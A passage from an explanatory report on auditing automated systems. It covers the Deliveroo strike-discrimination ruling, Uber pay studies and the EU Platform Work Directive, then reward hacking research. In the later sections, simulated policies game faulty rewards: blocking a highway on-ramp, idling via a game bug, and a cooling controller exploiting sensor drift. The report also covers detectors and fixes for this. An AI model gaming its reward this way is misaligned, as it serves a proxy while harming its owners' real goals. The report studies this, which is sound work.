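Deliveroo argued that a rider could protect the score by logging in and then refusing every order. Zompì answered that this meant going to the workplace, which is incompatible with a strike and often impossible for someone who is ill. Cancelling in advance would not have solved the problem, because the company could then find a replacement and the strike would have no effect. Riders could also get work without booking, but Zompì found that this did not make the booking system fair.

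The company also said that the platform did not know, or want to know, why a rider was absent. Deliveroo called this the program's "unconsciousness" and the unions called it "blindness". Both terms meant that the calculation ignored the reasons for absences, and Zompì identified this as the source of its potential to discriminate.

Madelli testified that Deliveroo corrected a rider's statistics in two cases: when an accident had demonstrably kept the rider from working consecutive shifts, and when Deliveroo's own system had crashed. A special program then simulated attendance or removed the absence from the record. Zompì concluded from this that Deliveroo could take the reason for an absence into account when it wanted to, and had deliberately chosen not to in every other case.

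Fernández Sánchez (2021), in *Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo*, remarks that the judge "humanises" a program. The judge does, but she also attributed the choice to Deliveroo, so her wording did not hide the owner's responsibility, as critics of such language fear. Fernández Sánchez thinks that the two exceptions might support a finding of direct discrimination, which is harder for a company to justify. Another legal scholar, Maria Vittoria Ballestrero, doubts this because nobody proved that Deliveroo had designed the rule to punish strikers. The unions alleged that the company introduced priority booking around the time of the riders' first strikes in 2017 and 2018. The ruling doesn't depend on that allegation, since Italian law does not require an intention to discriminate.

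On 2 November 2020, eight weeks before the ruling, Deliveroo stopped using the statistics to decide who booked first, and it asked the court to close the case for that reason. Zompì refused because the unions also wanted a declaration and damages, and the company had never accepted that they were right. She could not order Deliveroo to stop a practice it had already ended, so she ordered it to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the decision on its website. Wray's *Italian Union Hails Court Victory over ‘Discriminatory’ Deliveroo Algorithm* quotes Matteo Sarzana, the general manager of Deliveroo Italy, who disagreed with the ruling. He said that it concerned a booking system "that is no longer in use" and that the company would consider an appeal.

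### A penalty that rarely has to fall

Zompì was reasoning about a disposition whose trigger is a strike during a booked session and whose manifestation is a worse place in the queue. She did not need an example of either. European case law allows a finding of discrimination without an identifiable victim. Gabriele Fava objected that she had condemned Deliveroo for potential harm without finding any real case, but Fernández Sánchez calls this complaint unfounded. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm*, also describes the ruling as being about a "potentially discriminatory" system.

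Potential harm matters a great deal with a rule like this, because riders who expect to lose shifts may decide not to strike. Silvia Simoncini, a union official, testified that riders raised this worry whenever her union proposed a strike. Deliveroo's records could therefore contain very few riders who had lost work by striking, and an auditor who searched them for victims might wrongly conclude that the rule was harmless.

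A paired test avoids this problem because the auditor includes a strike in the test data. Deliveroo never revealed its formula, so suppose that reliability is the share of booked sessions that a rider attended. Two riders, Anna and Bruno, each booked 21 sessions, missed three earlier in the period, and then missed one on Saturday evening. On Saturday, Anna was on strike and Bruno overslept. The auditor enters both records, keeps every other rider's score fixed, and compares the results. The auditor then repeats the test with Bruno's reason changed to an accident that Deliveroo excuses.

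| Reason for missing Saturday | Sessions counted as attended | Reliability | Booking opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 17 of 21 | 81% | 17:00 |
| Overslept | 17 of 21 | 81% | 17:00 |
| Excused accident | 18 of 21 | 86% | 15:00 |

The booking times are based on an assumed cut-off between 81 and 86 percent, because Prisco testified that he fell from the second group to the third when his reliability dropped from 86 to 81. If his estimates of the hours are typical, Anna loses more than ten hours of work the week after her strike, in addition to the evening's pay.

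In many tests for discrimination, the warning sign is a difference in results, as when an employer interviews one of two applicants whose CVs differ only in the name. Here the court objects because Anna and Bruno get the same result. The test can show that the reason makes no difference, but whether it should is a legal question. The run with the accident shows that the company can take reasons into account when it chooses to.

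Anyone who knows that a missed session lowers the score, and that the calculation ignores the reason for the absence, can predict Anna's result without running the algorithm, as Zompì did. Deliveroo could have done the same, just as the courier firm could have found its rule's bias against slow unloaders.

The case for a test is stronger on the disputed question of whether cancelling a session less than 24 hours ahead hurt a rider's statistics. The unions said it did, and Deliveroo denied it. Deliveroo told riders on its website that a late cancellation did not affect reliability, but that the day would count among the 14 used for the statistics. Prisco said that late cancellations had caused his fall to 81 percent. Madelli first testified that they made no difference, then conceded that they could lower participation. One possible explanation is that the cancelled day counts as one of the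 14 and displaces an older day on which the rider worked a busy evening. Zompì decided from the documents and testimony that late cancellation could hurt a rider's statistics, and noted that Deliveroo had never explained the calculation. With access to the software, an auditor could have tested this by entering the same record twice, with the cancellation 25 hours ahead in one and 23 hours in the other.

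### Uber drivers' own records

Outsiders can rarely run such tests on a company's software, so most study the decisions it has already made. Some collect data from many workers. *FairFare* (2025), an American project, gathered data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers. On average, passengers paid $24.71, and drivers received $13.60 in base pay plus $2.82 in tips. Uber doesn't keep all of the difference, because some of it goes to fees.

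Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used data protection law instead. People in the UK and the EU can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. The University of Oxford researchers worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes such requests for drivers. They obtained the records of 258 Uber drivers in the UK, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data came in 40 to 45 files with no shared trip ID, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. Drivers helped to choose what the study measured.

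It mainly compares the years before and after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", which began in London in February 2023. Uber had previously based fares on time and distance and kept a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25. Under the new system, Uber sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using some factors it does not disclose.

Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 if waiting for a job counts as work, as an employment tribunal had held. Under Uber's definition, which counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the loss came from waiting time. Of 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Uber's average share of a fare stayed at 25 percent, as the company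 has said, but its median share was 29 percent, and on some trips it kept more than half.

Binns and colleagues do not attribute the fall in pay to the new system, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed. Their volunteers are a small fraction of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers with grievances may have been more likely to sign up. The variation in Uber's share is easier to attribute to the new system, because the share did not vary under the old one.

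Two of the researchers' other findings are weaker than they look. They report that Uber takes a larger share of expensive trips and that drivers earn less per minute on them, but they sorted the trips by Uber's share, which produces much of this pattern by itself. Suppose fares are £20 or £30, pay is £12 or £18, and the two are unrelated. Uber's share is then 10 percent when the fare is low and pay is high, 60 percent when the fare is high and pay is low, and 40 percent in the other two cases. The trips with the largest share therefore have high fares and low pay. The data do show that a higher fare no longer guarantees higher pay. To find out whether Uber's software pays drivers less because a passenger pays more, someone would have to run it on the same trip at two prices.

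The study also concludes that drivers can no longer rely on experience to predict what a trip will pay. The researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on another's. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. However, in the same study, models trained on 2017 and 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024, after the new pricing had begun. Those models should have failed too if old patterns had become useless. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the models or from the data, whose format Uber changed in February 2022.

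Uber rejected the study. In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), a spokesperson said that the company did not recognise the figures and that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier. The spokesperson added that every driver receives a weekly summary of what Uber kept. None of this contradicts the main findings. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more drivers work or if they work longer, and a weekly average does not show what share Uber kept of any single trip. Uber could settle much of the dispute by releasing hourly figures for all its drivers.

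### What European law requires of platforms

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, makes companies responsible for some of the investigation. It applies to apps that organise paid work and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Its definition covers any system that takes or supports decisions about matters such as pay or access to work, so it includes a simple scoring rule.

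Under Article 10, platforms must evaluate at least every two years how individual automated decisions affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. They must involve workers' representatives and give them the results. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee the systems. These people must have the training and authority to override decisions, and must be protected from dismissal for doing so. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or a violation of someone's rights, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account.

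Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of an automated decision, their relative importance, and how a worker's behaviour affects the decision. Giving Deliveroo's riders this information would probably have settled the argument about late cancellations without a court.

The directive does not prescribe how to evaluate a system, so an evaluation of "individual decisions" could consist of reviewing past ones. That could miss a rule that deters people from striking, since such a rule may leave few decisions to find. A platform that takes the phrase "high risk of discrimination" seriously would also test its system on hypothetical cases. Article 7 bans the use of personal data to infer someone's health or union membership, or to predict whether they will take collective action. Testing with invented riders such as Anna and Bruno should avoid that problem because it needs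 nobody's personal data.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws and that about half of the other states were debating bills. The fourth country is probably Lithuania, since *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) is filed under Lithuania and those three countries. It also notes that Hungary is not among the four. Poland missed the deadline too, according to *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (Interia, 2026). A month before the deadline, *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka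 and Kocher, 2026) reported that Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, had recently asked the government to present a draft bill.

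## A simulated traffic controller that blocks the on-ramp

People wrote the rules that planned Louisville's buses and ranked Deliveroo's riders, so someone who read those rules carefully could work out much of what the systems would do. A reinforcement learning policy instead learns its behavior from rewards, so there are no written rules to read. In a standard example of how this can go wrong, a simulated traffic controller was rewarded for the average speed of all cars. It learned to stop its cars on the on-ramp so that they never joined the highway.

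The example comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). They deliberately built nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments, trained policies of different sizes on them, and measured how well each policy served the intended objective.

### The car on the ramp

The traffic simulator, Flow, models a stretch of highway and a ramp that feeds it. Most of its cars follow a standard formula for human driving, which makes them go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The policy drives the few remaining cars. Its inputs are the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind. It can only set its own cars' acceleration.

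The true objective is to keep commutes short and acceleration gentle. In the proxy, Pan and colleagues replaced average commute time with average speed, a similar-sounding measure. Policies with small neural networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp permanently. Average speed rose because highway traffic no longer had to make room for merging cars, but average commute time also rose because the people on the ramp never arrived.

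An invented example shows how blocking the ramp can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges at 20 metres per second and the others slow to 25, the average speed is (20 × 25 + 20) / 21 = 24.8 metres per second. If the ramp car stays stopped on the ramp and the others drive at 30, the average is (20 × 30 + 0) / 21 = 28.6.

Merging is better when judged by average commute time. If every car has one kilometre to go and the ramp car merges, the highway cars take 40 seconds and the ramp car takes 50. Blocking the ramp saves each highway car less than 7 seconds, so the average commute is worse once the ramp car's journey exceeds about three minutes, and it keeps getting worse as that car waits. The average speed does not keep falling in the same way, because a stopped car's speed stays at zero however long it waits.

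The same arithmetic suggests that the tendency to block depends on how many cars are on the highway. With only three, merging gives an average speed of 23.8 and blocking gives 22.5, so a policy that maximises average speed should merge. Someone who tried the controller on a quiet road might see nothing wrong. A paired test could keep the ramp car the same and change only the number of cars on the highway. The real reward also includes acceleration and following distance, so a trained policy might switch from merging to blocking at a different number of cars than in this example.

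### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of faulty proxy. A proxy has the wrong weights if it includes the right quantities but gives some too much or too little importance. For example, a city that wants short commutes and low emissions may penalise hard acceleration, which raises emissions, too lightly. A proxy has the wrong concept if it replaces the goal with something similar, such as speed instead of commute time. It has the wrong scope if it covers too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

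The nine proxies covered all three kinds:

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true objective suffer? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration counts too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes count too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Only speed near the merge counts | Scope | Yes | Yes |
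| Epidemic | Health counts too little | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost is missing | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Smooth movement counts too little | Weights | No | No |
| Video game | Shooting carries a penalty | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies harmed the true objective as the networks grew, four of them suddenly. Wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, and wrong concepts in three out of four. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a slightly wrong weight is plausibly often harmless, because the policy still earns some reward for each thing its owner wants.

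The video game cases show that a poor proxy can also work well. In Riverraid, the player flies a plane over a river and scores points by destroying enemies. Pan and colleagues rewarded policies for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, then measured the ordinary game score. Larger networks shot less, but they steered better and survived much longer, so they scored higher by passing checkpoints. However, some policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game went on, which let them survive without playing.

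"No" in the table also refers only to larger networks. When Pan and colleagues trained a policy for longer on the game reward that undervalued smooth movement, performance on the true objective first improved and then declined. An auditor who stopped testing after the improvement would have approved a reward that later caused harm.

### A change that comes with size

Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes "phase transitions". They varied the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In the four cases, the proxy score rose quickly at some size while the true score dropped, and the policy usually began to behave visibly differently. Small policies gave little warning of this, so extrapolating from tests of several of them would have led to wrong predictions about larger ones.

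Network size is only one measure of how capable a policy is, and the other measures gave less dramatic results. When the traffic policy could set its acceleration more precisely, its proxy score stayed about the same and its true score fell. In the epidemic simulation, more testing for infections lowered the true score slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy. Neither result clearly shows a more capable policy gaining on the proxy at the expense of the true objective.

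Whether a system learns to hack its reward can also depend on the policy it starts training from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a toy world in which a robot should water tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing at a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. Reward hacking appeared when training started from a randomly initialized policy, but not when it started from one that already watered some tomatoes.

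A careful engineer could have found the flaw in the speed reward with the arithmetic above, without training anything, as with the courier firm's stranded parcels. But the same reward produced some policies that merged and others that did not. Checking the specification could show that blocking would earn more reward, but only running a particular policy could show whether it had learned to block.

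An engineer who has noticed the flaw in the reward can fix it. If nobody has noticed it, a firm might test a small policy, find that it merges properly, and later replace it with a larger one trained on the same reward. Because the specification has not changed, reviewing it would give the firm no reason to test again.

### Whose objective is the true one?

Researchers have to decide what the true objective is before they can say that a policy harms it. This seems easy in the traffic case, since few people would want a car to wait forever, but it is harder in the epidemic and insulin cases.

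The epidemic simulation models the spread of COVID-19 with data from Austin, Texas. Every day the policy receives test results and raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions, which has five stages. The faulty reward covers health and the economy but leaves out political backlash. Larger policies tightened restrictions sooner than smaller ones, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public might resent restrictions when few people are visibly ill, though many health officials would call it a success.

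The judgement depends heavily on one term in the true objective, which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) print in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. If ρ is the share of people who are infected, critically ill or dead, then raising restrictions by one stage while ρ is below 0.5 percent costs

10 × ((0.005 − ρ) / 0.005)².

The daily penalty for critical illness is 10 × C, where C is the share of the population that is critically ill. Tightening restrictions once when nobody is infected therefore lowers the score as much as having the entire population critically ill for a day. When ρ is 0.25 percent, it lowers the score as much as having a quarter of the population critically ill for a day. Few governments would accept that trade-off, so a fall in this score is weak evidence that the larger policies served people badly.

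In the insulin simulation, a policy decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient with little money, so they used health risk as the proxy and the patient's expected costs as the true objective. Larger policies lowered the risk but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with cost as the proxy and health as the true objective, so the generous use of insulin that counts as a fault in the first version counts as good treatment in theirs.

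Even average speed can be a legitimate goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) treat it as one of two objectives that the owner of a traffic controller might really have. If the owner cared only about average speed, a policy that blocked the ramp would serve its purpose. The word "disposition" is useful here because it describes what the policy tends to do without implying that the tendency is wrong. An auditor can establish that a controller stops cars on the ramp in heavy traffic and let the city decide whether that is acceptable.

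### Detectors of aberrant policies

Since the true objective is often hard to measure, Pan and colleagues looked for ways to detect a bad policy without measuring it. They gave each detector a trusted policy that people had checked and found acceptable, though not excellent. The detector runs the unknown policy and repeatedly compares that policy's action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same situation. It then takes either the mean or the range of these differences over the run and treats a large value as a warning.

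One of the researchers labelled the policies as acceptable or problematic based on their true scores, and the team left out ambiguous ones. The percentages below give the chance that a detector assigns a higher warning score to a random problematic policy than to a random acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of how much two probability distributions differ.

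| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Ramp, wrong scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Ramp, speed for commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

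Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. In the best-known case, where speed replaces commute time, two of the three did little better than guessing. The sample was also small, with seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones. That gives only 21 pairs to compare, so a score of 81 percent means the detector ranked 17 of them correctly.

These detectors measure how unusual a policy is, not how harmful it is. A policy that merges more skilfully than the trusted one will also act differently. This may explain the poor results for speed and commute time, where the trusted policy had a single hidden layer of four units and probably didn't drive very well. For this particular fault, an auditor would do better to count the cars that never leave the ramp, but they would have to suspect the fault already.

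Researchers have since reported higher scores for detectors on other tasks. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested a combination of six detectors on 2,156 expert-labelled training episodes from games, simulated robots and purpose-built environments. The combination caught about 82 percent of the reward hacking cases, and about 78 percent of its alarms were correct. However, two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true one, so they need a measurement that Pan and colleagues assumed was missing. Shihab and colleagues also reduced the frequency of reward hacking by up to 54.6 percent in controlled scenarios, but they found the trade-offs harder in more realistic ones, partly because false alarms have downsides.

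### A correlation that holds until someone relies on it

Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated human-like driving on the same highway and found that higher speeds went with shorter commutes. Their definition of reward hacking requires a proxy to have this correlation. The correlation broke down when they trained a policy to maximise speed, because the policy kept cars standing indefinitely on the ramp, a situation that human drivers rarely create.

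The correlation between two rewards therefore depends on which policy is acting. For the policies that Pan and colleagues trained, speed and the true objective were negatively correlated in the ramp case. In the other environments they examined, the correlation was positive and often strong, yet reward hacking still sometimes occurred, so a high correlation in past data does not show that a proxy is safe to optimise.

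Laidlaw and colleagues use the reference policy to limit the damage as well as to define it. Their method maximises

proxy score − λ√χ²,

where χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from that of the reference policy. The weight λ equals σ√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. A better proxy therefore needs a smaller penalty.

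As a simplified example, suppose human-like driving leaves a car standing on the ramp 1 percent of the time. If a new policy does so 2 percent of the time, χ² is 0.02²/0.01 + 0.98²/0.99 − 1, or about 0.01. If it does so 90 percent of the time, χ² is about 80. The penalty is therefore tiny for small departures from human-like driving but very large for blocking the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that if the gain in the proxy, measured in standard deviations, exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), the true objective must improve too. The proof assumes that the new policy never does anything the reference policy would never do.

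They compared this with the method common in training chatbots, which penalises differences in individual actions. In the insulin simulation, a policy can give slightly less insulin each time and still drive the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalties on individual actions did not improve on the reference policy there or in the epidemic. Penalties on the situations reached did better, as these true scores show (closer to zero is better):

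| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| Trained on the proxy with the best penalty | −1,150 | −10.24 | −47,600 |
| Trained on the true objective | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

With the speed proxy alone, the traffic policy scored about 25 times worse than human-like driving. The best penalty prevented this and achieved more than 80 percent of the possible improvement over the reference policy in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about 20 percent in the epidemic task. These figures are favourable to the penalties because the researchers used the true score to choose the strength of each one.

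Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that nobody could choose it this way in practice. Their method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of all the rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. In the traffic simulation, its worst-case score was about −270, compared with about −19,600 for the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. It scored lower on the true objective, at −750 compared with −666, but both methods did better than the reference policy's −1,004.

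In the epidemic simulation, Liu and colleagues found that the older method scored −12.84, slightly below the reference policy's −12.01, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition. The new method scored −11.01, but its user must still choose how strong a correlation to assume, and Liu and colleagues write that there is no principled way to choose it.

### Repairing the reward

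Another approach is to correct the proxy itself. Engineers normally do this by trial and error, training a policy, watching what it does and editing the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) automated part of the process. Their method trains a policy on the faulty reward and pairs its runs with runs of a reference policy. Someone picks the better run in each pair, and a second neural network learns a correction from these choices. The method adds the correction to the original reward and trains a new policy on the result.

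If a person prefers a run in which a car merges to one in which it stays on the ramp, the correction can make the reward agree by raising the reward for merging or lowering the reward for standing still. The method favours lowering it, on the assumption that a faulty reward usually overrates some bad behaviour. It also tries to leave the reward unchanged wherever the runs were already ranked correctly.

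The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in the traffic, epidemic, insulin and tomato environments. In all of these except traffic, the method was significantly better than every competing method at some stage of the process. In traffic, it roughly matched a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons without using the faulty one. But when the insulin policy was trained for much longer on its repaired reward, its true score eventually got worse.

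This method makes a behavioural audit part of training, since in each round someone compares what the new policy does with what a familiar one does. In the experiments, however, a computer made these comparisons instead of a person, using the true objective with some random error. Each round took 361 comparisons for traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the epidemic, which would be a lot of work for human experts. People might also miss faults that a formula would detect.

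Writing the reward correctly from the start would take less work. In their 2026 paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether a language model, Gemini 3, could write the reward from a description of what the owner wants. They compared how its reward and the true one ranked the same runs, with a score of 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. When the goal was only average speed, Gemini 3's reward scored 0.94 with a realistic description. When the traffic goal combined speed with safe distances and gentle acceleration, the score was 0.27. It fell to 0.17 with a more detailed description, written by a model that had seen the code of the true reward. For the epidemic objective with political costs, the scores were −0.37 with the realistic description and −0.14 with the more detailed one.

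The researchers then had the language model judge pairs of imagined outcomes instead of writing the reward. This helped in most cases, but the score fell to about zero with the realistic description of the combined traffic goal. The test measured only how the rewards rank runs, not how a policy trained on them would behave. Still, it suggests that a careful description of what someone wants can be a poor guide to the reward formula they need.

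### From the simulator to the road

Five harmful proxies out of nine is not an estimate of how often real systems fail, because Pan and colleagues introduced the faults deliberately and chose environments in which an owner has to balance several goals. A survey of rewards that companies use might find a much lower rate, or a higher one.

The ramp case is also unusually easy to diagnose. The simulator records every commute, so an engineer could have used commute time as the reward. Anyone watching a few runs would see the stranded cars. Companies more often use a proxy because they cannot measure what they want, and the resulting harm may be just as hard to see. The simulations show that a policy can score well while serving its owner badly, but they provide little evidence of how long such a fault would go unnoticed in a real company.

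The ramp-blocking behaviour is well established in the simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues obtained it in their own training runs, as did Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in 2025. But these teams used the same traffic model, so their agreement does not show that the behaviour would occur on a real road. The simulated drivers follow a fixed formula and never sound their horns, drive around a stationary car or call the police. A policy can also learn to exploit features that exist only in a simulator, as happened with the motionless plane in Riverraid. Finding out how much of this carries over to the real world therefore requires evidence from live systems, such as those that cool buildings or buy stock.

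Engineers can add a hard limit on waiting time, which would prevent this particular failure even if the reward still favoured it. But a test with the limit in place would not reveal what the policy would do without it. If the city later relaxed the limit to ease congestion, the cars might stop on the ramp again, so it would be worth first running the controller in a simulator without the limit.

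## Reinforcement learning in building cooling and inventory buying

Learned controllers have run a few cooling and heating plants, and they buy stock for some of the world's largest online shops. Their engineers' published accounts of training and testing describe several faults but no clear case of reward hacking in live use, although similar training repeatedly produced it in simulated traffic. Engineers may be preventing it, the systems may not have run enough for it to appear, or it may be that nobody has measured what would reveal it.

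### How the cooling controller chooses

Many large buildings stay cool by circulating chilled water. The water absorbs heat from the indoor air, chillers remove that heat from the water, and cooling towers release it outside. In most plants, hand-written rules determine how many chillers, towers and pumps to run and what target temperature, or setpoint, to give each chiller.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learned controller that DeepMind and Google built with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. It ran the chiller plants of a university campus and a commercial site with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in each five-minute step. This reward alone would favour switching the plant off. A list of constraints kept people cool,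 so most of the true objective is in the constraints rather than the reward.

The list contains 59 constraints on the controller's actions, such as the highest setpoint it may give a chiller, and 24 on later observations, such as the temperature of the water that reaches the building. The controller can always obey the action constraints, because it knows what it is about to do. It can only predict whether a sensor reading will stay within its limit. Every five minutes it goes through four steps:

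1. It lists combinations of 12 settings that satisfy all the action constraints. Without constraints, even a coarse grid has about 10 million combinations. With them, about 100,000 remain, which is also the most that the software will keep.
2. Ten neural networks predict, for each combination, the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest reading of each constrained sensor.
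3. The controller discards every combination that seems likely to break an observation constraint. It allows for error by adding the networks' disagreement, measured as a standard deviation, to their average prediction. If the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F, a disagreement of 0.3 is acceptable but one of 0.8 is not.
4. It picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for disagreement. Five percent of the time, it instead tries a promising combination whose effects are uncertain, which provides new data.

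The controller is partly a solver, because people wrote its constraints and search, and only its predictions come from training. The engineers retrained the prediction networks every day on the latest records.

In the live tests, the learned controller and Trane's rules alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and similar demand for cooling. The controller saved about 9 percent of the plant's energy on the campus and 13 percent at the commercial site. It did this partly by running the cooling towers harder, which used some extra energy but saved more in the chillers. It saved less in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was close to capacity and that left fewer choices. Engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the trial, so the savings over an ordinary plant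 might be larger.

### When no action is allowed

The building managers had never had to write down their limits so exactly. They could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they could not list every unacceptable one in advance. In some conditions, the constraints on the final list contradicted each other. For example, one constraint might require two chillers whenever demand is high, while another forbids restarting a chiller within two hours of stopping it. If demand jumps an hour after the second chiller stops, every option breaks a constraint. When no permitted combination remained, the plant went back to Trane's rules.

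Other constraints were too tight. Luo and colleagues regularly compared the controller's decisions with those of the old rules. Several times they found that the rules had taken an action the controller would also have chosen if a constraint had not forbidden it, so they worked with Trane to relax the constraint.

These were faults in the specification, and a more thorough check of it could have found many of them. For example, the engineers could have run the filtering step on the plant's past records and listed every time it left no options. But that would have meant running part of the system, since someone reading the 59 constraints one by one would have found each of them reasonable.

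### A model that ignored its own actions

Early versions of the neural networks had a worse fault. Their training data came mostly from Trane's rules, which barely varied many of the settings. Suppose the rules always set the chillers to 44°F while energy use rises and falls with the weather. A network can then predict energy use very well from the weather alone, but it will predict the same energy use at 46°F as at 44°F. The controller therefore rates all the candidate settings about equally, and noise determines which one it chooses.

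Engineers normally judge a network by its prediction error, the gap between its predictions and the records. Here that error was small, so it didn't reveal the fault. Luo and colleagues found the fault with a paired test, in which they took a recorded situation, changed only one setting, and compared the predicted effect with the effect they expected. They worked out the expected effects with cooling specialists and from past data. When the building needs about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts), two chillers use more power than one, but at 800 tons they use less. A network that ignores the number of chillers gets both cases wrong.

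They eventually had a few dozen such relationships and a large set of automatically generated tests. To combine them into one score, they took the average of

|predicted change − expected change| / scale

for each relationship, where the scale is a typical size for that kind of change, and then averaged over the relationships. If raising a setpoint by half a degree should save 10 kilowatts, the network predicts a saving of 2, and the scale is 10, that test scores 0.8. A perfect network would score 0. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to put a new model into use.

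The engineers fixed the fault by keeping only 50 of the 176 available measurements, so that the networks had less to rely on besides the actions. They also gave different predictions different sets of inputs. They trained the networks only on data from days when the learned controller was running, when the settings varied more, although they had about ten times as much data from the old rules. These changes sometimes raised the ordinary prediction error, but the engineers accepted this because the networks now predicted the effects of actions better.

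This is good evidence that a system with a correct objective and a good score on a standard test can still have a serious fault. It is weaker evidence that engineers need the concept of a disposition, since Luo and colleagues found the fault by applying what they knew about chillers. Their tests also checked only the networks' predictions, and only for effects that somebody had thought of. The tests could not reveal an unexpected tendency of the whole controller, whose behavior depends on the predictions, the constraints and the search together.

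### The two thermometers

The engineers did find one such habit by studying the controller in use. A master sensor measures the temperature of the water leaving the plant, and each chiller has its own sensor nearby. The two should roughly agree, but sensors drift. In one case a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor, so when the chiller was set to 45°F, the master sensor read 43°F. The constraint allowed up to 45°F on the master sensor, and warmer water takes less energy to produce, so the controller set the chiller to 47°F.

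Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement because the controller had learned to correct for a badly calibrated sensor. They are right if the chiller's sensor was faulty. But if the master sensor was reading too low, the water really was at 47°F, and the controller was saving energy by exploiting the error. The controller would behave the same way in both cases because its constraint applies to the measured temperature, not the actual one. An engineer could check which sensor was wrong with a calibrated thermometer.

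The habit meets this report's conditions for a disposition worth auditing. Nobody wrote it down, it lasts as long as the gap between the sensors, it matters if the building gets warmer water than its managers allow, and the managers can prevent it by recalibrating the sensors. It is also the closest thing to reward hacking in a live plant that the published account describes.

### Buying stock on replayed history

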